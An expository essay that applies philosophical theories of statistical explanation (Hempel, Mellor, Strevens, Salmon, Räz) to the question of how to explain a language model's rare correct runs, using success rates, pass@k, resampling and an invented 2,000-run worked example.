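# Explaining why an AI model succeeds on inputs it usually fails

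## What a low predicted success rate is, and what needs explaining

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works by continuing text. The same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so researchers describe its ability with a success rate, the share of attempts that end in a correct answer. On a hard problem this rate may be a few per cent. When the model does solve such a problem, it is unclear what would explain the success, or whether anything could. Philosophers of science have disagreed over a similar question about improbable events since the 1960s, usually using coin tosses, radioactive atoms and sick patients as examples.

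A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at one input, including any reasoning text it writes. The *predicted success rate* is the probability, estimated before anyone knows the outcome, that a model answers an input or a kind of input correctly. A *rare success* is a correct output when the predicted success rate was low.

### How a model produces a run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages for a mathematics problem. The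 model first generates a chain of thought, its written working, token by token. It then draws an answer given the problem and all of that working.

Each sampled token becomes part of the text that later probabilities depend on, so a single early token can redirect a run. If the model gives "expand" a probability of 90% and "substitute" 5% at some point in a solution, the sampler picks "substitute" one time in twenty, and the model then continues a text that has begun a substitution. The probability of an entire run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For a run of several thousand tokens, that product is tiny, whether the answer is right or wrong. The success rate on the problem is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that end correctly.

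The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same across repeated runs. For a model that uses tools, the surrounding software and its starting state must also stay the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines a success probability only for such a fixed configuration together with a fixed grader, the procedure that marks each output as a success or a failure. The only things that vary are the random draws and, for some tool-using models, the responses of the environment or a user.

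Most systems let the user set a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the 5% token in the example above never appears, and the model gives the same answer every time. Its success rate on a single input is therefore either 0 or 1, and a low but nonzero rate can only describe a set of inputs.

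In practice, some variation remains even at temperature 0. Horace He attributed most of it to server load in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes unpredictably with traffic (quoted in Willison 2025). Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

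A run at a temperature above 0 can also be repeated exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that lets a user do this by fixing the request's seed, the number from which the computer generates its random-looking draws. Someone who knew the seed could in principle compute the outcome in advance. A success rate is the share of runs that succeed across many seeds that nobody has picked for their results. Philosophers dispute whether objective probabilities apply to systems that are deterministic underneath. Woodward (2025) notes the dispute in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* but still uses coin tosses and roulette wheels as examples, as most writers on the subject do.

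### Three success rates

The phrase "success rate" can refer to a class of inputs, to one input, or to one run that is partly complete.

A *class rate* is the probability that a model succeeds on an input drawn from a given class, such as competition algebra problems. Milletarì and Kundu estimate it by running the model several times on each of a set of inputs, then averaging the success rates for the individual inputs. More runs on the same inputs can make the average for that set arbitrarily precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about untested inputs. The average can also hide large differences between inputs in the same class. An assessor, a separate predictor trained to estimate whether a given model will succeed on a given input, can also provide an estimate for a new input.

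An *input rate* is the probability that the model succeeds on one particular input, over all the runs it might produce. We estimate it by running the model *N* times and dividing the number of successes, *C*, by *N*. If the true rate is *p*, the typical error of this estimate is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. A small number of runs is therefore a poor guide to a low rate. If the input rate is 4%, for example, eight runs will all fail about 72% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that with *n* runs per problem, a rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero. The experimenters therefore drew at least 16,384 runs per problem for each model, and continued until they had ten successes or 32,768 runs.

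Recent models often succeed on some attempts at an input and fail on others. *Bank-World* (2026) tested agents (models that act through software tools) on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. In one of the test's two settings, Google's Gemini failed all eight attempts at six tasks and passed each of the other 19 on some attempts but not all.

A *prefix rate* is the probability that a run will succeed given the text written so far, the prefix. Bachmann and colleagues call this the potential. It equals the input rate before the model has written anything, and it is 1 or 0 once the model has given its final answer. A researcher can estimate it at any point in between by resampling, which means keeping the text up to that point, having the model finish it many times with fresh draws, and calculating the fraction that end correctly. Bachmann and colleagues used 128 continuations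 per point and found the estimates very reliable.

Sampling *N* continuations at every token of a run *T* tokens long requires roughly *NT*²/2 generated tokens, according to *Cliff Tokens* (2026). For 128 continuations at each point of a 1,000-token run, that is about 64 million tokens. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) uses less computation by training a reader. The reader receives the model's current state and a question about the chance of a correct answer from there, but not the original problem.

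### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model attempts one hard mathematics problem 2,000 times, with the same weights, prompt and temperature each time. In 100 runs it writes the same helpful substitution, replacing an awkward expression with a single variable, and 60 of these runs succeed. In the other 1,900 runs it doesn't write the substitution, and 20 succeed.

| Runs | Number | Successes | Success rate |
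|---|---|---|---|
| With the substitution | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Without the substitution | 1,900 | 20 | about 1% |
| All runs | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |

The run to be explained contains the substitution and succeeds, so it is one of the 60. Strictly, a prediction should exclude that run, but 79 successes in 1,999 runs is still 4% to the nearest whole per cent.

Runs with the substitution make up 5% of the total and succeed 60% of the time, so they contribute three percentage points to the overall success rate. The remaining runs succeed 1% of the time and contribute about one point. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two groups, because the typical error is about five percentage points for the 60% figure and about a quarter of a point for the 1% figure. The counts don't show whether the substitution caused the extra successes or tends to appear in runs that were already going well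 for some other reason.

The 60% is an average over 100 texts that share a substitution but may differ in everything else, including what comes after it, so it is also not a prefix rate. To learn the chance of success just after the substitution in one particular run, a researcher would have to resample that run from that point.

### Three things one might want explained

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* takes the term from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who used it in 1948 for the sentence describing the phenomenon. Someone who asks how the model managed to solve the problem could have any of three explananda in mind.

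One is that *this run succeeded*. This single outcome had a 4% probability before the run began. The alternative is that the same run, from the same prompt, ended in a wrong answer.

Another is that *at least one of many runs succeeded*. For a single input with rate *p* and *k* independent runs, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, since having no success means failing all *k* runs. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses this formula to define pass@k, a common measure of what a model can solve when it has several tries. At a rate of 4%, 17 runs give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, 100 runs give a chance of about 98%, and having no successes in 2,000 runs is practically impossible. So when somebody runs a model many times and shows only the attempt that worked, a success that looks astonishing alone may be what one should expect from the whole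 series.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a pool of more than *k* runs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, draws 256 runs per problem and computes the fraction of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain a success. The formula in terms of *p* applies to one input at a time, and using a class rate for *p* can give a wrong estimate. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications for 581 programming problems, three times each, and solved between 56% and 58% of them in each round. If every problem had that success rate, the model would have solved about 92% of them at least once in three tries. It actually solved 75.6% at least once and 34.8% all three times.

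Graders of mathematics tests generally check only the final answer, so a success in the series may not reflect sound working either. Bachmann and colleagues found runs by older, small models in which the prefix rate stayed near zero until the very end, when the model produced a correct number that its working did not support. They judged most of these to be lucky guesses and showed that such guesses can inflate pass@k considerably. A lucky guess still counts as a rare success under the definition above, but explaining it would have little to do with mathematical reasoning.

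The remaining thing to explain is why the success rate is 4% rather than 0% or 40%. This question is about the model's behaviour on the problem in general, and it would be worth asking even if nobody had singled out a particular run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction in an example from social science, between asking why a particular boy, Albert, became delinquent and asking why delinquency is more frequent in some groups of boys than in others.

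A rate in this sense is a probability, which Woodward distinguishes from a relative frequency, the proportion observed in a series of trials. If the true rate is 4%, the chance of getting exactly 80 successes in 2,000 runs is about 4.6%, and 79 and 82 are each nearly as likely. The 80 successes are evidence about the rate, but explaining why the rate is 4% may not explain the outcome, that is, why there were 80 successes rather than 82.

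Philosophers disagree about which of these facts a probability can help explain. Hempel held that an explanation must show that the outcome was to be expected with high probability. Wesley Salmon held that it must cite the factors that change the outcome's probability, even if the resulting probability is low. Woodward holds that statistical theories explain the probabilities themselves, and that a probability, high or low, never explains a single outcome.

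## The view that an explanation must make the success probable

Carl Hempel began with explanations in which strict laws and the facts of the case logically imply the event. His 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* takes an example from the philosopher John Dewey. Dewey had washed glass tumblers in hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while and then shrank back. The tumblers had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. Anyone who knew these facts and the gas laws could have deduced that the bubbles would appear.

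Many laws state only probabilities. Penicillin cures most streptococcal infections but not all, so a patient called John Jones who took it was very likely, but not certain, to recover. Hempel held that this law and the fact that Jones took penicillin can still explain why he recovered. He called the pattern inductive-statistical explanation, because the premises support the conclusion without proving it and one of them is a statistical law.

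### The inductive-statistical model

Hempel wrote such an explanation as a short argument:

```
p(G, F) = r
i is F
============ [r]
i is G
```

*F* is a kind of case, such as treating a streptococcal infection with penicillin, *G* is an outcome, such as recovery, and *i* is the individual case. The top line is the law that an *F* has probability *r* of being a *G*. The double line means that the premises support the conclusion without proving it, and the *r* in brackets is the strength of that support. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, accepts the argument as an explanation only if *r* is close to 1, though he sets no minimum that applies to every case.

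The law has to concern a kind of event that could recur indefinitely. Hempel would not count "Sixty of these 100 runs succeeded" as a law, because it only describes a sample. The corresponding law would be that runs of this kind have a 60% chance of success, however many the model produces.

Hempel wanted a high probability because he thought an explanation should show that the event "was to be expected". He called this nomic expectability, meaning that the event could have been expected on the basis of laws. He argued that information can't show why an event happened unless it gives us good grounds for believing that the event did happen.

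It follows that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had had the same information in time, but a good prediction need not be an explanation. Hempel points out that measurements can strongly support the belief that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without explaining why it rises. Similarly, forecasts from an assessor that reliably identifies the inputs a model will solve may be excellent grounds for expecting a success, but they don't include a law that connects the success to the facts of the case.

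The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations could never have been predictions. For example, investigators may conclude that metal fatigue brought down a bridge after ruling out overloading and outside damage, and their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough may be the collapse itself. Hempel replied that anyone who had known the severity beforehand could still have predicted the collapse. Similarly, someone might say that a language model's run succeeded because its opening lines set the problem up well, when the only evidence of a good set-up is the correct answer. But a researcher can check the set-up independently by resampling from the end of the opening lines.

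### Which facts the explanation must include

A single case belongs to many classes, and the probability of the outcome can be high in one and low in another. In a malaria example from Hempel's 1968 paper, 90% of people who catch the parasite develop the disease, and 95% of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. Jones has caught the parasite and has the gene. We can argue from true premises that he will very likely fall ill, and also that he will very likely stay well. If both arguments were acceptable, we could explain either outcome.

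Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. An explanation must place the case in a class specific enough that, as far as we know, any narrower class containing the case would give the outcome the same probability. In the example, people who have both the parasite and the gene stay well 95% of the time. The explanation must use this figure, so we can explain why Jones stayed well. If he had fallen ill, we could not have used the 90% figure to explain it.

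Two kinds of narrow class can't be used to explain a success. The first is the class of runs that end correctly, which has a success rate of 100% by definition, so a run's membership in it doesn't explain why the run succeeded. The second is a class defined by naming the individual case, such as "the runs without the substitution, together with run 37", because this doesn't describe a kind of event that can recur.

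The original requirement was hard to meet because a researcher needed a probability for every narrower class to which the case was known to belong. A run may be longer than average, mention a particular theorem and contain a spelling mistake, and nobody has success rates for all the combinations of these features. Hempel therefore revised the requirement to cover only features for which we know a probability. But if we know separate probabilities for two features of a case, we also need the probability for cases that have both.

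Suppose that runs with a certain opening succeed 95% of the time, that the rate falls to 10% if the model then makes a sign error, and that it returns to 95% if the model notices and corrects the error. A successful run contains all three steps. Under the revised version, a researcher who knows these rates can't explain the success by citing the opening alone, even though the final rate is the same, because the run also belongs to the class of runs with that opening and a sign error, which succeed 10% of the time. The explanation must also include the error and the correction.

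What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what people know, and Hempel accepted this. On his account, the same success may be explained for a researcher who knows that the run contains a helpful step, but not for one who knows only the model's overall success rate on the problem.

### Flukes and the bar of one half

Critics objected to Hempel's view that explanations are arguments, because people who ask for an explanation normally already know that the event happened and don't need an argument to convince them. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepts this criticism but defends the demand for high probability on other grounds.

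He starts from the idea that we ask for an explanation of something when, for all we know, it might not have happened. This is why explanation matters less in mathematics, where a proof usually shows that a result could not have been otherwise. Strict laws and suitable facts together rule out the possibility that the event would not happen. When no such laws are available, the higher the event's probability, the closer we come to ruling that possibility out.

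Mellor also proposes the test that nothing can explain an outcome if it would explain the opposite outcome equally well. If a model has a 4% success rate on a problem, someone who cites that rate to explain a success could have cited it, with more reason, to explain a failure. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon accepted that the same facts can explain either outcome. Mellor thought this amounted to giving up the idea of explanation.

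His test leads naturally to a threshold of one half. If the known facts give an outcome a probability above 50%, they favour it over its opposite, which has a probability below 50%. Mellor counts something as an explanation from this threshold on, and as a better one as the probability rises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise gives a value below 0.5 as an example of a probability too low for Hempel's model. Hempel's wording, "close to 1", suggests a higher threshold.

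An advantage of this view is that it doesn't require us to explain flukes. If a model picks at random among four options and chooses the right one, most people would say it was lucky and there is nothing more to explain. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, however, held that once a radioactive substance has emitted a particle, we can explain the emission completely, because we can describe exactly what took place. Hempel replied in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) that an explanation is circular if it includes the fact that the particle was emitted, and otherwise can only show how probable the emission was. By the same reasoning, the full transcript of a lucky run describes the success without explaining it.

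A sharp threshold has the awkward consequence that a success with a probability of 51% has an explanation, while one with a probability of 49% has none. Michael Strevens avoids this in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000) by holding that high probabilities explain better than low ones, but that low ones still explain.

Strevens argues from how evidence supports theories. Physicists accept statistical theories partly because of what those theories explain, and an observation supports a theory more strongly the more probable the theory made it. This would be puzzling if a low probability explained as well as a high one. Mellor notes a similar connection between the rule of believing the best explanation of the facts and the rule of preferring the hypothesis that makes them most probable.

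To illustrate the argument with the earlier example, suppose a researcher learns that one of the 2,000 runs succeeded but has lost the transcript. Success is about 57 times as probable in a run with the substitution (60%) as in one without it (about 1%). The success is therefore strong evidence that the model wrote the substitution, which is also the better explanation of the success. This comparison uses no threshold. By the same measure, a hypothesis that gave success a 4% chance would do 40 times better than one that gave it a 0.1% chance, which fits Strevens's claim that low probabilities explain something.

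The argument is weaker if there can be evidence without explanation or explanation without evidence, and Mellor himself insists that the two are different. Strevens's position also conflicts with Mellor's test, since a 4% success rate would weakly explain a success and strongly explain a failure. But Strevens's position is easier to hold for cases where the probability is near the middle, and it keeps Hempel's idea that an improbable success is at best poorly explained.

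### Applying the model to the 2,000 runs

On Hempel's or Mellor's account, a researcher who knows only the overall success rate of 4% can't explain the successful run, because failure was the sensible prediction at that rate.

Once the researcher learns that the run contains the substitution, the requirement of maximal specificity means the researcher must use the 60% success rate instead of the 4% rate. The 60% rate exceeds Mellor's threshold of one half, though the evidence that the true rate does so is not overwhelming. If the true rate were exactly one half, 100 runs would produce 60 or more successes about 3% of the time. The 60% rate does not clearly meet Hempel's own threshold. If a run with the substitution had failed, the 60% rate could not have explained the failure.

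High probability isn't sufficient for an explanation, either. Hempel's 1962 essay discusses a flagpole that subtends an angle of 45 degrees from a point 80 feet away on level ground. These facts and the laws of geometry imply that the pole is 80 feet high, but they don't explain its height. Hempel found no clear rule in ordinary usage for excluding such cases. Similarly, 95% of the runs in which a model writes "this agrees with the check above" might succeed, but only because the phrase tends to appear when the work is already right. The substitution is a more plausible explanation because it could have helped the model reach the answer, but its 60% success rate alone doesn't show that it did.

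A more serious objection is that the explanation only replaces one improbable event with another. The model had a 5% chance of writing the substitution that led to the success, so someone surprised by the success has as much reason to be surprised by the substitution.

Hempel's 1962 essay contains an example with the same structure. There are 1,000 urns with 100 balls each. One urn has 99 white balls and one black ball, and the rest have only black balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, and the ball is white. The chance of this was 0.001 × 0.99, or about one in a thousand, but it was 99% given that the ball came from the mostly white urn. Hempel used the example to show that the same draw can look almost impossible or almost certain depending on how we describe it. His rule of using the narrowest class for which a probability is known gives the 99% figure. The white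 ball is then explained by the choice of urn, which itself has no explanation.

A defender of the view can say that this is normal, because every explanation takes something for granted. Dewey's account of the bubbles, for example, doesn't explain why he was washing dishes. "Why did the run succeed?" and "Why did the model write the substitution?" are different questions, and we can answer one without the other.

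This reply is correct, but it means that explanations can't always be chained together. With strict laws they can: if the prompt guarantees the substitution and the substitution guarantees success, the prompt explains the success. But if one step makes the next 70% likely, and that step makes success 70% likely, the chance of succeeding by this route is only 49%. In the example, only 3% of runs succeed by way of the substitution, so the reply doesn't explain why the model solved the problem when given this prompt.

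Choosing a better step can't remove the improbability either. Let *p* be the chance of success at the start, and suppose some runs reach a point from which the chance of success is at least *q*. At least a fraction *q* of those runs go on to succeed, so the share of runs that reach such a point can't be more than *p*/*q*. For a problem with a 4% success rate, at most 6.7% of runs reach a point from which success is 60% likely, and at most 4.4% reach a point from which it is 90% likely. Every rare success therefore includes something improbable, which may be one unusual token or a series of many slightly unusual ones.

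Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a researcher resamples the successful run from just before the final answer and finds that the model succeeds 99% of the time from there. The run now belongs to a narrower class with a known and different success rate, so an explanation that cites only the substitution no longer qualifies, and the researcher has to cite nearly all of the working. As researchers measure the run in more detail, the explanation that the requirement selects moves closer to the answer and explains less of how the model found it. Hempel's account has no rule about how early an explanation should begin.

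### At least one success in 100 runs

The view works much better for a series of runs. By the pass@k formula, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent runs at a 4% success rate is 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98%. At the same rate, 74 runs are enough to bring the probability above 95%. This fits Hempel's schema, with *F* as "a series of 100 independent runs at a 4% success rate" and *G* as "contains at least one success". The law gives the outcome a probability close to 1, and anyone who knew the rate could have predicted it. Hempel used a similar example, in which ten tosses of a fair coin produce at least one head with a probability greater than 99.9%.

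The calculation explains only why the series contained a success. If run 37 was the one that succeeded, its own chance was still 4%, and the other 99 runs did not raise it. Mellor makes the same distinction about ten tosses of a fair coin that all come up tails. The coin's fairness made it very probable that the tosses would not all come up heads, so it explains why they didn't, but it doesn't explain why they all came up tails.

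The series also shows that statistical explanations cannot always be combined. Each failed run had a 96% chance of failing, so we can explain each failure separately. But if all 100 runs had failed, we could not combine these explanations to explain the whole result, because its probability was only 1.7%. Explanations based on strict laws can always be combined. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel regarded this as an unavoidable and basic difference between statistical and deductive explanation.

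Hempel's approach can also explain the 4% rate itself. He called an explanation that derives one probability from others "deductive-statistical". In the 2,000-run example, the 4% can be derived this way from the rates with and without the substitution, and the derivation is valid whether the resulting rate is high or low.

### The paresis objection

The best-known counterexample to Hempel's view comes from Scriven. Paresis is a form of paralysis and dementia that can develop years after a person contracts syphilis. Only people with syphilis get it, and in the figures Salmon uses, about 25% of untreated cases lead to it. If a patient develops paresis, a doctor will naturally explain it by the untreated syphilis. But the doctor could not have predicted it from the syphilis, because most untreated patients never develop paresis.

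A language model could produce a similar case. Suppose a model never solves a certain problem unless it first proves a particular lemma, and a quarter of the runs in which it proves the lemma succeed. It seems reasonable to say that a run succeeded because the model proved the lemma, even though proving it gave only a 25% chance of success. Salmon's alternative, on which an explanation cites whatever changes the probability, allows us to say this.

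Hempel denied that syphilis alone explains paresis. He compared it to a ticket in the Irish sweepstakes, a large lottery. A ticket is necessary for winning, but it does not explain why a particular person won first prize. The comparison has some force, although a ticket has a tiny chance of winning, while the chance of paresis with syphilis is a quarter. Strevens's position handles this difference better, since it allows syphilis to be a modest explanation of paresis and a ticket to be an extremely poor explanation of a win.

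Mellor answers that "explain" has two senses. In the weaker sense, a fact explains an outcome by making it more probable than it would otherwise have been, so syphilis explains paresis. Syphilis is also a basis for predicting paresis in this sense, since we have more reason to expect paresis in someone with syphilis than in someone without it. In the stronger sense, the known facts must make the outcome more likely than not, so syphilis neither explains paresis nor provides a basis for predicting it. Mellor can thus keep the link between explanation and prediction, but only by conceding that, in the weaker sense, a fact can explain an outcome that remains improbable.

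Hempel can also reply that the explanation is incomplete. He discusses a similar case in which a man dies of pneumonia, a disease that most patients survive. The pneumonia alone doesn't explain the death, but the death may have been probable if the infection was very severe and the man was old or weak. Similarly, some further fact about the patients who develop paresis might raise the probability from 25% to nearly 100%. This is a reasonable guess in medicine, but Hempel could not promise that such a fact always exists. He accepted that some basic laws of physics may be statistical, and he did not think an explanation was incomplete merely because it used a statistical law. If no further fact could raise the 25% figure, he would have to say that no individual case of paresis has an explanation.

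With a language model, researchers can look for the missing facts by resampling from the point where the model has just proved the lemma. If the success rate from that exact text is 25%, nothing earlier in the run can raise it, because every continuation starts from the same text. The difference between successes and failures must arise later, in the tokens the model writes and the random draws behind them. Fixing all of those draws would make the output certain. Suppose the researchers find a later step after which success is 90% likely. An explanation that includes this step meets even a high probability threshold, but by the *p*/*q* limit, the model had at most a 28% chance of reaching such a step after it proved the lemma.

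## The view that an explanation must cite what changes the probability

Almost all colds clear up within a week, whether or not the patient takes vitamin C. If John Jones takes vitamin C and is well within a week, Hempel's model still seems to let the vitamin C explain his recovery, because a true statistical law about colds treated with vitamin C and a true fact about Jones make his recovery very probable. Salmon describes several cases of this kind in *Statistical Explanation* (1971). In one, a man takes his wife's birth control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. In another, which Salmon takes from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, a sample of table salt dissolves in water after somebody has cast a "dissolving spell" on it. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so even requiring a probability of 1 would not exclude the spell from the explanation.

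Similar examples are easy to invent for language models. If a model adds two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, it presumably does so just as often for users who own a dog, but nobody would explain a correct sum by saying that the user owns a dog.

Salmon argued that these explanations fail because they cite facts that make no difference to the probability of the outcome. Untreated syphilis does raise the probability of paresis, although that probability remains low. He therefore required statistical relevance instead of the high probability that Hempel had required. A factor is statistically relevant to an outcome if the outcome's probability differs with and without it.

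### Salmon's model step by step

Salmon treats a request for an explanation as a question of the form "Why does this member of class *A* have property *B*?" The question itself supplies the initial class. For the successful run in the earlier example, *A* is the set of all runs the model might produce on that problem, and *B* is success. A factor *C* is statistically relevant to *B* within *A* if and only if

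P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*),

where the vertical bar means "given". The answer to the question then takes four steps:

1. Find the probability of *B* in the initial class.
2. Divide the class into cells that do not overlap and together cover all of it, using relevant factors, until no further relevant factor divides any cell.
3. State the probability of *B* in each cell. No two cells may have the same probability.
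4. Say which cell contains the case in question.

In the example, the initial probability is 4%, and the substitution divides the runs into two cells. If no other factor divides them further, the complete explanation is:

```
P(success | substitution)    = 60%
P(success | no substitution) = about 1%
This run contains the substitution.
```

Salmon thought an explanation should list the factors relevant to an event and show how strongly one should have expected it. He denied that an explanation is an argument meant to convince anybody that the event was to be expected, so the list has no conclusion. Anyone who has the list knows what odds to accept on any future run, and Salmon asked what more an explanation could give.

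The list covers every cell, including those that don't contain the case. Suppose that 15 of the 20 successes without the substitution came from 30 runs in which the model tried small numbers first. The second cell would then split into one with a 50% success rate and one with a rate of about 0.3%. By Salmon's standard, though not under Hempel's model, the explanation of the run *with* the substitution would have been incomplete even before anyone noticed this, because the list left out something that affects success on the problem.

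Salmon also proposed a measure of how uneven the initial class is. It averages, over all the cases, the squared difference between the overall probability and the probability in the case's cell. Salmon multiplied this average by four to get a scale from 0 to 1, a step omitted here. In the example the average is about 0.0165. At an overall rate of 4%, the largest possible average is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384, which would require one cell where every run succeeds and another where every run fails. On this measure, the substitution takes us 43% of the way from knowing only the overall rate to being able to predict every run.

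### Homogeneous classes

Salmon calls a class homogeneous for an outcome if no one could, even in principle, divide it into parts with different probabilities of that outcome without already knowing which members have it. The last condition comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who used it to define random sequences. If someone draws balls from an urn and the outcome is red, we may select "every third draw" or "every draw with the left hand", because we can tell which draws these cover before seeing the balls, but we may not select "every draw of a red ball".

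Hempel had also excluded classes like "the runs that succeed", but only when the probability in the class followed from the mathematics of probability alone. Salmon objected that this lets in disguised versions of such classes, such as draws of a ball whose colour lies at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet. Hempel's rule doesn't exclude this class because knowing that all those balls are red requires a fact about colours as well as probability theory. For a language model, the equivalent would be "runs whose last line is *x* = 12" when 12 is the correct answer.

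Salmon admitted that the line between permissible and impermissible divisions might be difficult to draw precisely. This is especially true for a run, because there is no sharp boundary between the working and the answer. The equation just before the last line may already determine that *x* is 12, and it isn't obvious whether a class defined by that equation describes how the model reached the answer or merely repeats it.

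Salmon also looked for the broadest homogeneous class, whereas Hempel looked for one that was sufficiently narrow. "People with colds who took vitamin C" meets Hempel's requirement, since no narrower class has a different recovery rate. But taking vitamin C doesn't change the recovery rate among people with colds, so under Salmon's requirement the explanation may not mention it.

Researchers rarely know that a class is homogeneous. Salmon calls a class epistemically homogeneous if nobody knows a factor that would divide it, and practically homogeneous if people know such a factor but can't easily find out which cases have it. Coin tosses are only practically homogeneous, because someone who measured a throw in enough detail could predict how the coin lands. Uranium atoms seem to be strictly homogeneous, because physicists have found nothing that distinguishes the atoms about to decay from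 the rest.

Runs of a language model resemble the coin tosses. A seed fixes all the random draws, and the user or the software chooses it before the run begins, so dividing the runs by seed is permissible. Every cell would then have a success rate of 0 or 100%. Merging the cells with equal rates, as Salmon's third step requires, would leave a group of seeds that lead to success and a group of seeds that lead to failure. "This run had one of the successful seeds" satisfies Salmon's model perfectly, but it is a poor explanation of how the language model solved the problem. Salmon's official definition requires strict homogeneity, but he allowed readers to substitute epistemic homogeneity. Anyone who applies his model to language models has to make that substitution and treat the draws as random.

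### Screening off

A falling barometer is relevant to storms, since storms are much more common on days when the barometer drops suddenly. Michael Scriven used this example to argue that a good basis for prediction need not explain anything. Salmon replied that relevance can itself show why the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Among days with a sudden, widespread drop in atmospheric pressure, storms are equally common whether or not a particular barometer falls (a broken one might not fall). Once we know about the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. Salmon, borrowing a term from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, said that the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

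Formally, *D* screens off *C* from *B* in class *A* if and only if

P(*B* | *A*, *C* and *D*) = P(*B* | *A* and *D*) ≠ P(*B* | *A* and *C*).

Screening off works in only one direction here. The barometer does not screen off the atmospheric pressure, because when the barometer falls, storms are more common if the pressure has also dropped widely than if it has not.

Now suppose that 175 of the 2,000 runs begin with the word "Notice". Of these, 49 succeed, or 28%, compared with 31 of the other 1,825, or 1.7%. A researcher who had recorded only the opening words would find that "Notice" raises the success rate from 4% to 28%, and would have a relevant factor to cite. Adding the substitution changes the picture:

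| Opening word | Substitution | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Notice" | Yes | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| "Notice" | No | 95 | 1 | about 1% |
| Another word | Yes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Another word | No | 1,805 | 19 | about 1% |

If *C* is "begins with 'Notice'" and *D* is "contains the substitution", the formula gives 60% = 60% ≠ 28%, so the substitution screens off the word. The reverse is not true, because among runs that begin with "Notice", the success rate still depends heavily on the substitution. The word predicts success only because 46% of the runs that begin with it contain the substitution, compared with 1% of the others.

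By Salmon's rule, a factor loses its explanatory value if another factor screens it off. The requirement that no two cells have the same probability leads to the same result, because it merges the table's four rows into two and removes the opening word from the table.

The percentages match exactly because the example is invented, and real counts almost never would. With 12 successes in 20 runs, the typical error is about 11 percentage points, so among runs that contain the substitution, the word might still make a moderate difference that is too small to detect with so few runs. A claim that one factor screens off another is therefore a claim about the underlying rates, and supporting it often takes far more runs than showing that a factor is relevant.

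### Homogeneous partitions and neural networks

Statisticians have a similar way of discarding details that don't matter. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of some data that keeps all the information the data contain about a quantity of interest. For estimating a coin's bias from 100 independent tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the heads and tails adds no information about the bias. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if it discards as much as possible while remaining sufficient, which means it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic.

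Tim Räz, a philosopher of science, proved in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022) that Salmon's homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. In the example, suppose the data record a run's opening word and whether it contains the substitution, and the aim is to predict whether the run succeeds. A summary that keeps both facts is sufficient but not minimal. A summary that keeps only whether the run contains the substitution is also sufficient, because the opening word makes no further difference to the chance of success. This summary is minimal because runs with and without the substitution have different chances of success, so merging the two groups would lose information. These groups are the two cells of Salmon's partition.

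Räz used the equivalence to connect Salmon's model to deep neural networks, the family of systems that includes language models. The connection runs through the information bottleneck, a method developed by Naftali Tishby and colleagues for compressing data *X* into a representation *T* that still helps to predict a target *Y*. The method looks for the *T* that minimises

I(*X*; *T*) − β I(*T*; *Y*),

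where I measures how much information one variable carries about another. The first term penalises *T* for keeping details of the data, the second rewards it for information about the target, and the number β sets the balance between them. A minimal sufficient statistic is the special case in which *T* loses no information about *Y* and keeps as little else as possible. According to one theory of deep learning, training leads a network's layers towards solutions of this problem. A network that sorts photographs would, for example, gradually discard the lighting and the background and keep what distinguishes cats from dogs.

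The equivalence is a mathematical result, but the connection to networks is looser. The bottleneck problem generalises minimal sufficient statistics and allows some useful information to be lost, and researchers dispute whether training produces this kind of compression. Räz also calls the resulting notion of explanation "subcausal", meaning it concerns statistical relations and leaves open what causes what.

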